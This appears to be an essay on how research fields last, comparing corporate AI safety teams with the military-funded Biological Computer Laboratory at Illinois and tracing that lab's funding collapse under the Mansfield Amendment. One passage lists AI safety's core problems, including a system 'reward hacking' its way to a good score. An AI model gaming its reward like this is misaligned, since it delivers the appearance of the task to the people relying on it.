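# AI safety teams inside companies compared with cybernetics laboratories funded by the military

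## Patrons, hosts and what makes a research field last

The Biological Computer Laboratory (BCL) at the University of Illinois, the leading American centre for cybernetics, wound down between 1974 and 1976 after the US armed forces stopped funding its research. In May 2024 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dissolved its Superalignment team, which it had set up less than a year earlier to find ways of aligning AI systems more capable than people. Does employment by companies give a research field a more lasting base than military grants did? A field's fate can also differ from a team's, since a subject may flourish elsewhere after a laboratory closes, and a team may keep its name and budget long after its original research has stopped.

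### Cybernetics and the Macy conferences

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals, machines and societies. Its central idea is feedback. The usual example is the thermostat, which *The Cybernetics of Philanthropy* (Shaker and Plater, 2026) also uses. A thermostat has a goal (the temperature someone has set), takes in information (the room's current temperature) and passes it to a furnace or air conditioner that can change the room's temperature. The thermostat then takes in the new temperature, and the loop repeats.

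Engineers had built such devices since the steam-engine governors of the nineteenth century, but the wider idea came out of war work. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns that would use tracking data to calculate where an enemy plane would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, as *The Birth of Cybernetics* recounts, but it led Wiener to think of all purposeful behaviour as a system repeatedly reducing the gap between its current state and an intended one. That description applies equally to a gun tracking a plane and a hand reaching for a glass. Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth published the argument in 1943, and Wiener named the field in his 1948 book *Cybernetics*.

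The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a private philanthropy whose mandate was to aid medical research, paid for the field's early meetings. It funded ten conferences between March 1946 and April 1953, nine in New York and the last in Princeton. Warren McCulloch, who studied the brain and nervous system, chaired all ten, and Frank Fremont-Smith ran them for the foundation. The core group of about twenty included Wiener, the mathematician John von Neumann, the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, and many psychologists and psychiatrists.

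*The Macy Conferences*, a chronicle by the American Society for Cybernetics, suggests that a common subject was slow to form. The series changed its title three times. The word "cybernetics" entered the title only at the seventh meeting, in 1950, because Heinz von Foerster, the Austrian physicist who edited the proceedings and later founded the BCL, found the existing title too long. Participants began arguing at the first meeting about whether the brain works in discrete steps, like a digital computer, or with continuous quantities, and they were still arguing at the seventh. Max Delbrück, a geneticist the group hoped to recruit, came once and later called the meeting "vacuous in the extreme". Neither Wiener nor von Neumann attended from 1951 on. In 1952 McCulloch remarked that growing secrecy around some members' projects was keeping relevant work out of the discussion. In his summary of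 what the ten conferences had agreed on, he wrote that the members knew one another better and had learned "to fight fair in our shirt sleeves".

Whitaker (2003), in an essay also titled *The Macy Conferences*, concludes that the meetings spread cybernetics more than they created it. In his account, the main ideas had already been raised at a meeting in 1942. The mathematicians and psychologists who attended the conferences stayed in their professions, and nobody became a "cybernetician". Because the members earned their living in other fields, the end of the series did them little harm, but it was also nobody's job to carry cybernetics on.

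### What a safety team does

AI safety is much younger. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates its formal shape to the mid-2010s, when AI systems were coming into practical use. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), the field began with thinkers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who treated very capable AI as a possible threat to human survival, and got its technical programme from a paper called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. That paper set out five problems:

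- a system may do damage on the way to its goal;
- it may find a way to score well without doing the task ("reward hacking");
- people may be unable to check all of its work;
- it may try something dangerous while it learns;
- it may behave badly in conditions unlike those of its training.

Several lines of research grew from this list. Alignment is the attempt to make a system pursue what its developers or users intend. Control is the study of ways to constrain a system whose alignment may have failed. Interpretability is the study of a model's inner workings, which even its makers mostly cannot understand.

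A frontier company is one that builds the most capable general AI models, and a safety team is a group there whose stated task is to study or reduce the dangers of those models. The work is largely experimental. Companies train their models partly by having people rate the answers, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which becomes less effective as the answers become too hard for people to judge. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes what it took to be the companies' best plan for that stage, which was to push the method as far as it would go, then use more capable AI systems to strengthen human supervision, and eventually have partly aligned systems help with alignment research. The post considers this probably the closest thing to a plausible plan that anyone had, and finds that embarrassing. Only people with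 access to very capable models and a great deal of computing power can try the plan.

### Who pays and who employs

The patron is whoever pays for research and can stop paying. The host is the organisation that employs the researchers and houses their work. One organisation may be both.

The BCL's host and main patron were separate institutions. The university housed the laboratory, and the armed forces, above all the Air Force, provided most of the money. Von Foerster had come to Illinois in 1949 to head an electron tube laboratory in the department of electrical engineering. By 1958, according to the University of Illinois' *Heinz von Foerster*, he had secured Air Force money for the BCL. The armed forces could end the grants but could not dismiss him from the university. He held his post before their funding began and kept it after the funding ended, until he retired in 1976.

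This separation leaves time to look for other money, but does not guarantee that there is any. In October 1973 von Foerster presented his ideas to the staff of the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, a large private foundation. Shaker and Plater found letters in which a senior programme officer hoped in January 1974 that the trustees might authorise some projects, but had decided by July that the formulae suited "some breed of brain" that had not yet evolved. The talks were about using cybernetics to guide charitable giving rather than about rescuing the laboratory, but they show that a new patron's polite interest may not lead to a grant.

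In a company safety team, the patron and the host are usually the same organization. The company pays the salaries, employs the researchers and decides what they may publish. It also owns the models they study and the computers they use. Illinois had no close parallel, since the Air Force did not own the subject matter of cybernetics. A researcher who leaves the company can keep working with models that companies sell access to or release openly, but she loses access to the unreleased ones and the chance to change how the company trains its next model. A single management decision can therefore remove the funding, the jobs and the research material at once.

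Housing AI safety teams inside companies still has advantages. A company with large revenues can pay for experiments that no university could afford, its funding does not depend on a yearly vote in a legislature, and it can apply its safety researchers' findings directly to its products. The worry is that the company also sells the technology whose dangers the team is supposed to find.

AI safety research has patrons and hosts besides companies. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) listed research centres and philanthropies alongside industry leaders as having taken an interest in the field. Governments have since joined them. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes public institutes, particularly in the United States and Britain, that aim to do technical research with their own staff, fund outside work and form partnerships with universities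 and companies. These institutions may make the field less vulnerable to the loss of a company team.

### The tests of institutional footing

Institutional footing here means whatever lets a field outlive any one patron, host or founder. The five tests of it used here are permanent posts, the training of successors, the number of independent funders, survival after the founder leaves, and the survival of people and ideas elsewhere. American cybernetics illustrates all five. Most of the evidence comes from the writings of Stuart Umpleby, who took his doctorate at Illinois in 1975 and became president of the American Society for Cybernetics in 1980. He worked in the field and championed it, which makes his unflattering account of its organisation more credible.

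A post counts as permanent here if the host fills it again with someone in the same field when the holder leaves. By that standard, cybernetics had very few permanent posts. *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States* (Umpleby, 2008) reports that American universities set up some cybernetics programmes, but that these usually ended when their founders retired or died. Umpleby attributes this to the way universities are organised by discipline, with established departments often seeing a field that crosses their borders as a threat. Tenure protected individual professors, but a department of electrical engineering that loses a cybernetician has no particular reason to hire another.

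The founder's departure exposes the weakness. At a university, that may take decades, and the programme can look solid until then. Staff at technology companies change jobs much more often, so a safety team may lose its founder within a year or two of starting. Appointing a successor proves little about whether the work will last, so it is more useful to check whether the budget, staff and original questions remain.

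The BCL trained successors well. Umpleby lists himself, Klaus Krippendorff, Alfred Inselberg, Crayton Walker and Roger Conant among its graduates. But a laboratory can train successors without its field establishing academic programmes where they can work. Forty years after his doctorate, Umpleby wrote in *Cybernetics* (2015) that no academic programme in the United States covered the broad field, and that authors in Europe and China now supplied most of the articles in its journals, which Americans had once dominated. Companies do not award doctorates, so they must hire most of their researchers from universities or teach them on the job.

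The funders that matter most to count are those that could each keep the work going if the rest withdrew. In the late 1970s, a small project in cybernetics had only one. A grant from the National Science Foundation, the US government's main funder of basic research, let cyberneticians and systems scientists across the country confer by computer, which then meant long-distance telephone charges. When the grant ran out after three years, the universities would not pay the telephone bills, and Umpleby estimates that almost fifteen years passed before costs had fallen enough for academics to use email regularly. Counting funders also takes some care, because one may be passing on another's money. Umpleby also reports that the CIA passed part of the money for its experiments with LSD and other drugs through the Macy Foundation.

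A field's own society, journal and meetings can make up for some of this, since they belong to no single university, but in cybernetics they were weak too. The American Society for Cybernetics dates from 1964, and its founders included people from the CIA, the Atomic Energy Commission and IBM. Umpleby traces the society's origin to the Cold War, when the Soviet government was funding cybernetics generously and some American officials feared a "cybernetics gap". In the 1970s the society lost an arbitration against the publisher of its journal. The journal continued without the society and printed mostly engineering papers while the field was turning to biology and the social sciences. A rival association then formed in Philadelphia, and from 1974 to 1980, according to Umpleby's *ASC History*, nobody held a cybernetics conference in the United States. Until 1995 the society's office moved every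 three years to wherever the new president worked, and each president had to open a bank account and learn how to file the tax return. The reunited society usually had fewer than 400 members. In 1987 it decided to concentrate on second-order cybernetics, von Foerster's programme for treating the observer as part of the system under study, and after that it had about a hundred members.

AI safety has had similar gaps. According to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, it had no independent conference in 2021 and relied on workshops at the large general AI meetings. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, an attempt to index current projects, criticised the field for having "nearly no ratchet", meaning that researchers had no common knowledge of which lines of work were active, which had been abandoned and why, and which had only been renamed. This is a serious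 problem in a field whose teams reorganise often, because successors cannot pick up dropped work if nobody has recorded that it was dropped.

Cybernetics did far better on the last test, which is where a field's people and ideas go. Umpleby traces four lines of descent from the founders. The work of von Neumann and Alan Turing went into computer science, AI and robotics, and Wiener's went into electrical engineering. McCulloch's became second-order cybernetics, while Bateson and Mead carried theirs into anthropology, psychology and family therapy. This dispersal also meant that later researchers reinvented ideas they had not read. Umpleby's example is the research on complex systems around the Santa Fe Institute, which rarely cites the earlier work. Feedback control spread more easily than the general science of purpose, which was left behind because engineers could use feedback control without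 it. Something similar could happen to AI safety if product teams took over its techniques and dropped its questions about catastrophe.

Whether the name matters is open to dispute. The Australian National University still has a School of Cybernetics, which claims the older field's legacy in *The new cybernetics*. Andrew Pickering, a historian of the field, is more pessimistic. In a talk to the Cybernetics Society (*Pickering's Cybernetics*, 2025), he called cybernetics "a backwater" and named "regularising the social basis" as its great unsolved problem. He had tried holding small gatherings, which went well but did not last.

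Not everyone blames the lack of posts and money. Pickering faults the cyberneticians themselves, who in his view gave up the robots, artworks and experiments that had drawn the public and ignored likely allies in other fields. Umpleby grants that they never agreed on fundamentals. The Open University's *Symbolic AI and Cybernetics* adds that work across so many disciplines was hard to sustain, and that cybernetics aimed at understanding while its rival, AI, promised useful machines soon. It also dates the decline of cybernetics to the 1960s. If that is right, the field was already losing ground while the Air Force was still paying, so the loss of that funding explains why the laboratory closed better than it explains why the field declined.

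## The Biological Computer Laboratory, 1958 to 1976

Heinz von Foerster reached the United States in 1949 with few publications and no doctorate. He had sat the examinations at Breslau in 1944 but could not supply the proof of "Aryan" descent that the degree required. The historian Albert Müller, in *A Brief History of the BCL* (2000), describes him at that stage as a technician and inventor rather than a scientist. In post-war Vienna he had earned half his living at a communications company and half as a radio journalist, and he had written a small book about memory. A copy reached Warren McCulloch, who invited him to the Macy conferences and helped him get his post at the electron tube laboratory in Illinois.

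Transistors were making tubes obsolete, and von Foerster wanted to work on cybernetics. He took a sabbatical to study the nervous system, first with McCulloch at MIT and then with Arturo Rosenblueth in Mexico. According to Jamie Hutchinson's *"Nerve center" of the cybernetic world*, he was struck that neurons are slow, yet large numbers of them finish huge calculations quickly because they all work at once. He wanted to build machines that worked the same way. The BCL opened on 1 January 1958 as a division of the electrical engineering department, and as far as Müller can tell, the university let him run it however he liked.

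For its first ten years the BCL did research and almost no teaching. Its students earned wages on research projects and followed no set curriculum. Gordon Pask from England and Lars Löfgren from Sweden came as visiting professors and stayed in touch for years. Two other guests, W. Ross Ashby and Gotthard Günther, received permanent professorships. Ashby was an English psychiatrist who had written one of the standard textbooks of cybernetics, and Günther was a German philosopher who worked on systems of logic with more than two truth values.

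### Machines modelled on nerves

The best known of the early machines was the Numarete, an object counter that Paul Weston designed and named as a graduate student. Peter Asaro, in *Heinz von Foerster and the Bio-Computing Movements of the 1960s*, puts its cost at $1,200 in 1961. Its face was a 12-by-12 grid of photocells. When someone laid opaque objects on the grid, a display showed the count a fifth of a second later, regardless of the objects' shape or position.

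The machine began by finding edges. Each of its circuits took the signals from three adjacent photocells, doubled the middle one and subtracted the other two. If a lit cell counts as 1 and a dark cell as 0, the result is 0 when all three cells are lit (2 − 1 − 1) or all three are dark. Only a circuit next to an edge gives a different result. For example, if the middle cell and one neighbour are lit and the other neighbour is dark, the result is 2 − 1 − 0 = 1. Each object that crosses a row has two edges in that row, so the number of objects in the row is half the number of edges.

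A large object crosses several rows, so the machine had to avoid counting it more than once. Asaro reprints a caption from *New Scientist* that gives the rule. From one strip of the grid to the next, the number of edges rises by two where an object begins and falls by two where it ends. Each object therefore adds four to the total of these changes, so the number of objects is a quarter of the total. Asaro adds that the machine could also handle objects with holes, but the caption's rule alone would count a ring as two objects, because a ring adds eight to the total.

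The Numarete counted objects without going through them one by one. It switched on its rows in sequence to save parts, so Asaro calls its status as a parallel computer ambiguous, but all the circuits within a row worked together. A planned version with 400 by 400 photocells would have counted 20,000 objects a second. Von Foerster and Weston showed the small version on national television.

Murray Babcock, another graduate student, built two machines. His Adaptive Reorganizing Automaton was a network of artificial neurons joined by paths that conducted better the more they carried, so signals increasingly followed routes that earlier signals had taken. It had no practical use, and Asaro regards it as a theory in physical form that let people watch a system organise itself. Babcock's Dynamic Signal Analyzer was more practical. It imitated the inner ear with a bank of filters, each tuned to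 a different pitch, and picked out the main frequency of a sound while the sound was still arriving. The Air Force paid for the analyzer. Weston told Asaro that it was delivered to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, but he did not know what experiments anyone did with it there. Müller writes that the military never used or valued anything the BCL supplied.

### From self-organisation to the observer

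The theory behind Babcock's automaton started from the question of how living things grow and evolve into more ordered forms when, by the second law of thermodynamics, order in a closed system decays over time. At the first conference on self-organising systems, in 1959, von Foerster answered that organisms take in energy and order from their surroundings, so order can grow locally while disorder increases overall. He also proposed a principle of "order from noise", by which random disturbances can help a system settle into a more ordered state.

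These ideas put the new laboratory at the centre of a lively field. Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy and Herbert Simon, who were then founding artificial intelligence, attended the same conference as McCulloch and Pask. In June 1961 the BCL held its own symposium near Urbana, with guests including the economist Friedrich Hayek and the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy. The laboratory also did applied work, including studies of how the body produces white blood cells. Von Foerster reused the mathematics from this research in a 1960 article in *Science* on population growth. According to Müller, the article's forecasts did better than those of ordinary demography into the 1980s.

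In the mid-1960s von Foerster went to Santiago to visit the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana, who had earlier worked at MIT, and invited him to Illinois. At the BCL Maturana wrote *Biology of Cognition*, which the laboratory issued as a report in 1970. It led towards the theory of autopoiesis, which he developed with his student Francisco Varela. An autopoietic system continually makes its own parts, as a cell makes its molecules and membrane, so it remains one thing while its material changes. Ricardo Uribe, an engineer who joined the BCL in 1973, produced the first computer model of the idea, in which links in a chain decayed and re-formed without the whole falling apart.

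Maturana and von Foerster were both turning their attention to the observer. In definitions that Umpleby reprints, von Foerster called first-order cybernetics the cybernetics of observed systems and second-order cybernetics the cybernetics of observing systems. A first-order account of a thermostat explains how the device holds a room at one temperature. A second-order account also covers the person who decided to treat the device and the room as a system, including how that person's perception works. Umpleby defended including the observer in the University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020), pointing out that somebody has to think of the hypothesis, run the experiment and interpret the result.

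By 1970 the laboratory had shifted its focus from machines to language and social questions. Its main project in its last years was a store of knowledge that ordinary people could question in everyday English from terminals where they lived and worked. The system would reply with an answer, or with a question to bring the user closer to one, and would add the user's question to the store. Nobody built the system, which Müller thinks resembles early non-commercial ideas of the internet.

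### Twenty-five grants

Müller reprints a list of the BCL's grants and contracts that the laboratory published in 1975. Of its 25 entries, 17 are military: 15 from the Air Force, one from the Navy and one from the Army. Eleven of the Air Force entries came from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR). Of the eight non-military entries, two came from the National Institutes of Health, two from the National Science Foundation (NSF), two from private foundations, one from NASA and one from the federal Office of Education.

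So 68 per cent of the grants were military, but the military share of the BCL's money remains unknown, as does the total it received over its lifetime. The list gives titles, dates and names but no sums, and a one-year contract counts as much in it as a four-year one. *The End of the Biological Computer Laboratory*, a later paper by Müller, gives dollar figures only for sums the BCL requested between 1970 and 1973, which offer some idea of scale. In 1970 von Foerster asked AFOSR for $69,875 for the first year of a two-year project, and in 1971 he asked for $50,000 for the first year of its continuation.

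The usual account, given by both Hutchinson and the University of Illinois Distributed Museum, is that von Foerster started the laboratory with Air Force money. The list shows that the contract that began on opening day came from the Navy, and that the first Air Force contract followed in May 1959. The Navy was also the first military patron to leave, but the BCL continued because it had other funders. Asaro reports that the Navy suddenly cancelled its funding at the end of 1963, which ended plans for a bigger Numarete, although the list has the contract expiring in July 1961.

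Counting the grants active at different dates shows how that protection wore away:

| Date | Air Force | Other military | Civilian agencies and foundations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1963 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| July 1968 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| December 1969 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| December 1970 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| December 1972 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| December 1973 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In 1963 half of the BCL's grants came from sources other than the Air Force. The NSF funded nothing there after that year, and the last grant from the National Institutes of Health ended in 1966. Four of the seven grants active in July 1968 ran out by August 1969, with no obvious successor on the list of grants. By this count the decline began in 1969, a year earlier than Müller dates it, while the laboratory's friends at AFOSR were still in their jobs.

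The university and the department covered only a fraction of the BCL's costs, and the laboratory had to pay even its secretary out of research money. This gave von Foerster unusual freedom, since the department could not threaten to cut a budget it did not provide. It also meant that the university was not used to paying for cybernetics. Hutchinson's later essay, *Of Phantom Limbs and Foreign Bodies* (2013), uses a phrase from an interview with von Foerster to describe the laboratory in its good years as a "milking cow" for the administration, presumably because universities keep part of every grant for overheads.

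### The money runs out

The Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR) dealt with the BCL through its Directorate of Information Sciences. An AFOSR report lists Harold Wooster as the directorate's head and Rowena Swanson as its project scientist. In December 1969 the directorate was still publishing surveys of its work, such as *Information Sciences--1968*, which has chapters on documentation, linguistics, bionics (engineering modelled on living things) and information theory. Wooster and Swanson then lost their positions, and the Air Force dissolved the directorate. To the scientists they had supported, it seemed to happen overnight.

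Ernst von Glasersfeld, who ran an AFOSR-funded project at the University of Georgia, was among the first to learn that the money had stopped. His contract ended in December 1969, and the office had telephoned to say that it would renew it with more money and at least one extra member of staff. On 6 January 1970 he received a telegram from Washington saying that there had been no money since December. He had three other people on the payroll. He believed that Wooster and Swanson were forced out mainly because they were civilians in an Air Force office. Swanson's plan for a centre for cognitive science in Georgia, in which the BCL was to take part, ended too.

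The end took longer at Illinois, and Müller follows it through letters between the von Foersters and the Günthers. In June 1970 Günther wrote from Hamburg to ask what chance the group had of surviving. Von Foerster replied in July that he was in Washington nearly every other week looking for someone to take over the Air Force projects, in offices where everybody feared dismissal or transfer. He called it "a madhouse full of paranoiacs (with justification)". Back in Illinois, the staff wrote proposals and reports past midnight, even on weekends. He was also getting as many students as possible through their doctorates and into jobs so that he wouldn't have to support them the next year. In August Edward Jordan, the head of the department, told Günther that AFOSR would not fund his new proposal, and Günther's grant ended in September.

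The Office of Education stopped funding the BCL at the same time. Von Foerster had asked it for $139,000 to continue a study of computer memory for another year, but no such grant appears on the list. AFOSR paid for one more project, the question-answering system, from October 1970. In 1971 von Foerster asked for two more years of funding for it. The grant ended in September 1972, and after that the BCL had no military funding.

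By then he had made his largest bid, the BCL's February 1972 request to the NSF for $917,841 over four years. The money was to develop the question-answering system as a means for citizens to identify and solve public problems. The request came to about $229,000 a year, more than three times what von Foerster had requested from AFOSR for the first year of its last project. The application, to the Research Applied to National Needs programme, named specialists from several departments, including education and music. The NSF turned it down, and Hutchinson considers the laboratory's fate settled from that point. In June Weston asked a different AFOSR directorate, the one for electronics and solid-state physics, for $99,906, also without success.

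In August 1972 von Foerster wrote that the BCL was down to one employee, a young woman called Kathy, and that he was paying her wages and all other expenses himself. A month later he had no secretary. In May 1973 he visited the director of the last government office that had not yet refused him, and learned that it had no intention of paying. He telephoned his wife Mai that evening and told her that at his age he did not want to teach introductory electrical engineering. They spent June and July in Chile, where he taught with Maturana, and left shortly before the military coup.

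One application succeeded. In June 1973 von Foerster asked the POINT foundation in San Francisco for $16,000, and the grant ran from September 1973 to August 1974. It paid for *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, a 523-page anthology summing up the laboratory's work, which his students compiled in a year-long seminar. The grant was about a third of what he had wanted from the Air Force for a single year, and it was not enough to continue the laboratory's work.

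He decided to retire in the summer of 1974 and waited for the vacation to tell Jordan. He told Mai that Jordan sighed audibly with relief at the news. Twelve graduate students still had degrees to finish. The department gave him an office where he could supervise them and a room for his reprints. He sorted the files, sent papers to the university archives and offered the instruments to other laboratories.

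The laboratory's closing date depends on which event a writer counts as the end. The University of Illinois Library's *The Cybernetics Thought Collective (Digital Surrogates)* gives 1974 as the end of Heinz von Foerster's professorship and directorship, and the last grant expired that August. Hutchinson and the alumni association give 1975. In July of that year Mai von Foerster wrote that her husband was still trying to answer hundreds of requests without any staff, like an amputee with phantom pain, and that she wished he would tell people the BCL was closed. The University of Illinois Distributed Museum gives 1976, by which time the last doctoral students had left and Kenneth Wilson, a former student, had put the laboratory's collected works on microfiche. Umpleby also dates von Foerster's retirement to 1976, and von Foerster later remembered leaving on his 65th birthday, which was that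 year. Mai's letters, which have the advantage of being written at the time, place the retirement in the autumn of 1974, when he was 62.

### Money and the other causes

Müller concludes in his later paper that the BCL declined only for lack of funding. The letters support him on timing, since the staff were working at full speed when the money stopped. But he also mentions in that paper that no successor was available, and he reports several other troubles in his earlier history. The shortage of money also needs explaining, because von Foerster spent four years looking for another patron in a country with many of them.

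Even the Air Force's withdrawal has more than one explanation. Umpleby blames the Mansfield Amendment, a clause in the military procurement act for fiscal year 1970 that limited defence research money to work with a direct military use. Müller accepts this but adds the removal of Wooster and Swanson as a cause. The law alone cannot have ended the funding immediately, because AFOSR began its last grant to the BCL in October 1970, when the new rule already applied. The BCL had probably depended on Wooster and Swanson, who understood its work, and the law probably made it harder to justify that work to their replacements. The law did not apply to the Office of Education or the NSF, although it may have led more researchers to apply to them.

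In von Foerster's papers, Müller found anonymous comments from reviewers who had turned down the BCL's late proposals. A specialist in perception thought the proposed machines could not deal with even the known range of human mental states. A computer expert wanted a different programming language. A third reviewer, probably a social scientist, doubted that studying cognition would benefit society, and a fourth, familiar with the rival work at MIT, found the plan "so incredible that I hardly know how to describe my reaction". Each judged an interdisciplinary project by the standards of a single discipline. *Revisiting Warren S. McCulloch* makes a similar point about American funding agencies in general, which had grants for computing but were unfamiliar with the philosophy and physiology behind the BCL's research on cognition.

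Some of the doubts were fair. Müller estimates that the laboratory produced more usable results in its early years than later, when von Foerster became more interested in the theory of knowledge. The question-answering system needed a computer that could understand ordinary English, which nobody then had, though von Foerster told Müller decades later that the chances of success had been "extremely good". According to Hutchinson, von Foerster had trouble keeping his Pentagon sponsors convinced of that project's value, apart from the change in the law.

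Asaro points to a technical reason for the BCL's loss of position. By the late 1960s researchers were simulating neural networks on digital computers. They could copy a program to tape and run it in another laboratory the next day. Building on the Numarete meant spending months making one, and two copies of a hand-built analog machine might behave differently. Simulations filled the conferences on self-organising systems and bionics before those conferences stopped. The BCL had already lost the speciality it was known for when the Air Force withdrew its funding.

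The BCL's relations with its university were also bad. In 1968 students asked von Foerster for a course on heuristics, the study of how people and machines solve problems. Seventy enrolled, and as their final project they published *The Whole University Catalog*, an irreverent guide to the campus, which they sold for a dollar. It included a survey in which participants listed interests such as "LSD", "beat the system" and "finding Nirvana". A state senator who chaired a commission on campus unrest called von Foerster to testify about what the senator considered filth, and the university tried to dissociate itself from the book. Von Foerster believed that only tenure had saved his job. According to *Heinz von Foerster's heuristics course*, the experience turned the BCL towards unconventional teaching. The laboratory was therefore doing more of what had annoyed the administration just as it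 began to need the administration's help. No source reports that the university took money away, and there was little to take. But Jordan's sigh suggests that nobody there was looking for a way to keep the BCL open.

Finally, the laboratory depended on von Foerster. Maturana recalled that von Foerster visited each research group and understood them all, while the groups did not necessarily understand one another, and he could not remember anything he would call a meeting of the BCL. Müller finds the same pattern in who cited whom. Such a laboratory is hard to hand over, and neither of the other two permanent professors was well placed to take it on. Günther was eleven years older than von Foerster, and Ashby returned to England in 1970, according to Hutchinson, though Müller says he held his professorship until 1972. Von Foerster was finding jobs elsewhere for the younger people who might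 have taken over.

The BCL shrank to almost nothing between 1970 and 1972 because it lost its AFOSR money. The reviewers, the lost technical lead and the quarrel with the university help to explain why nobody replaced that money. If the Air Force had kept funding it, the BCL would have had more years of research, but it would probably still have closed when von Foerster reached retirement age, as most American cybernetics programmes did when their founders left.

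### Where the people and ideas went

Stefano Franchi, who interviewed von Foerster in the 1990s, reported that nobody at the University of Illinois remembered the laboratory ten years after it closed. Its building has since been demolished. In 2010 the artist Kevin Hamilton, who had worked at the university for some years before learning of the laboratory from a documentary film, installed a permanent exhibit about it in the lobby of a campus research institute. Two years later the institute closed off the exhibit's end of the lobby to make a conference room.

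A few people continued the work locally. Uribe stayed and taught generations of electrical engineers. The composer Herbert Brün, who had taught cybernetics courses with von Foerster, later helped found a School for Designing a Society. Asaro first came across the BCL's archives in the 1990s through Brün's composition seminar.

Von Foerster moved to California, taught at San José and Stanford, and built a house on a hill near Pescadero. Through Gregory Bateson, he came to lecture regularly at the Mental Research Institute in Palo Alto, a centre for family therapy. Second-order cybernetics suited that work because a therapist who talks to a family becomes part of what he is observing. Umpleby credits it with a significant impact on family therapy in the late 1970s, and management consultants later took it up. Citation maps by the historian of science Günter Küppers, which Hutchinson reproduces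 in *Of Phantom Limbs and Foreign Bodies*, show von Foerster at the centre of a network of authors that kept growing long after 1975.

The largest new readership was in Europe. In 1984 the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann published *Soziale Systeme*, a general theory of society that relied heavily on von Foerster's ideas about observers, self-reference and self-organisation. Umpleby credits Luhmann's writings with also introducing European social scientists to autopoiesis. Engineers at Illinois had seen little use for this work, but it became standard reading for people with no interest in building computers in the German-speaking countries.

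## The Mansfield Amendment and the fall in military money for universities

The law that Umpleby blames for the end of the BCL's Air Force money applied to all research funded by the Department of Defense. Senator Mike Mansfield of Montana, the Democratic majority leader, proposed it, and Congress passed it in November 1969 as section 203 of the military procurement act for fiscal year 1970. It barred the department from spending the act's money on any research project or study without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

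American universities had come to rely on federal money within a generation. *The Endless Frontier* (Stephan, 2015) cites an estimate that universities and medical schools spent $31 million on research in 1940, almost all of it from endowments, foundations and donations. By the time the NSF opened in 1952, with a budget of $3.5 million, the armed forces were already established funders. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) reports that from 1945 to 1970 few funders gave American universities more research money than the Department of Defense, and that none was more important to engineering and the physical sciences.

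An executive order of 1954 had already set out the principle behind section 203. It made the NSF increasingly responsible for general-purpose basic research and told other agencies to keep to research closely related to their missions. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which checks federal spending for Congress, examined AFOSR and found that the Pentagon had given its research offices no guidelines for applying the order. According to GAO's *Need to Strengthen Management Control Over the Basic Research Program*, AFOSR interpreted the order broadly and did not record its reasons for choosing projects. One project that the auditors thought remote from the Air Force's mission was a $261,000 study of how computers might analyse English sentences. Its subject was close to the question-answering system for which the BCL won its last AFOSR grant.

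Mansfield objected to universities' dependence on military money. Using NSF figures, he said that the Pentagon's request for fiscal 1970 would put $311 million into academic basic research, against $277 million from the NSF. *Congress Requires Relevance for DOD Research*, published in Physics Today in February 1970, reported that he wanted to cut the military sum to a quarter of the NSF's by the end of fiscal 1971. If the NSF's spending had stayed the same, that would have meant about $69 million, a cut of more than three-quarters. He left it to the president and Congress to decide whether civilian agencies should make up the difference, and said that a smaller total "would not be a national calamity". John S. Foster Jr., the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, disputed the figures, saying that the $311 million included a good deal of applied research, much of it classified,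 and that the Pentagon did not support more academic basic research than the NSF.

The Vietnam War had made military money for universities contentious, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research. *William A. Bardeen* (2026), a biography of the physicist, connects the amendment with university protests against the war. Physics Today found some researchers worried that they would have to defend their work to militant students if they told the Pentagon it was militarily useful. Other scientists welcomed the prospect of less military influence. Some members of Congress were angry with the universities over the protests. Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203*, from July 1970, reported that the House Armed Services Committee was considering denying defence research money to colleges where protesters disrupted lectures.

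### How the Pentagon applied the rule

In November 1969 Foster's office told Senator William Fulbright that the Defense Department had long supported only relevant research, and that Foster did not expect "any new type of review or selection". Mansfield answered that Congress "does not attempt to enact futile gestures". David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, then promised Mansfield that the department would end projects that failed the amendment's test.

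On 2 December Packard ordered project managers to explain in writing how each new or continuing project related to a military function. He also asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider examining the marginal cases. The Academy did not want to judge projects by their military relevance rather than their scientific merit, at least until the Defense Department had acted itself.

Nobody at the top of the department defined "direct", "apparent" or "specific". In April 1970 an official in Foster's office told GAO auditors that there should be no specific criteria. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, sent to Mansfield that June, reported that the auditors had also heard that the right phrases could make nearly any project sound relevant. Donald MacArthur, one of Foster's deputies, had already told Physics Today that it was very difficult to connect a project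 to a specific military function in one step, "but I could show it in three steps".

The outcome therefore depended heavily on who was judging. In the Navy, six officials reviewed each project in turn, and each could overrule the one before. The first two, who worked directly with the programmes, rejected 5 of 200 projects in general physics, but the Navy eventually rejected 47. When the same thing happened in astronomy, the Chief of Naval Research suggested that senior reviewers were less enthusiastic about the projects than the people directly involved.

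The Air Force made rejection even easier, since one panel member's vote was enough to put a project on the irrelevant list. Its reviewers rejected 88 astronomy projects, but the deputy for laboratories restored 73 of them. He explained that the reviewers came from other sciences and seemed not to know how the work might help with communications and surveillance. A project without a knowledgeable supporter in the right office was in danger of rejection, which fits the BCL's dependence on Wooster and Swanson.

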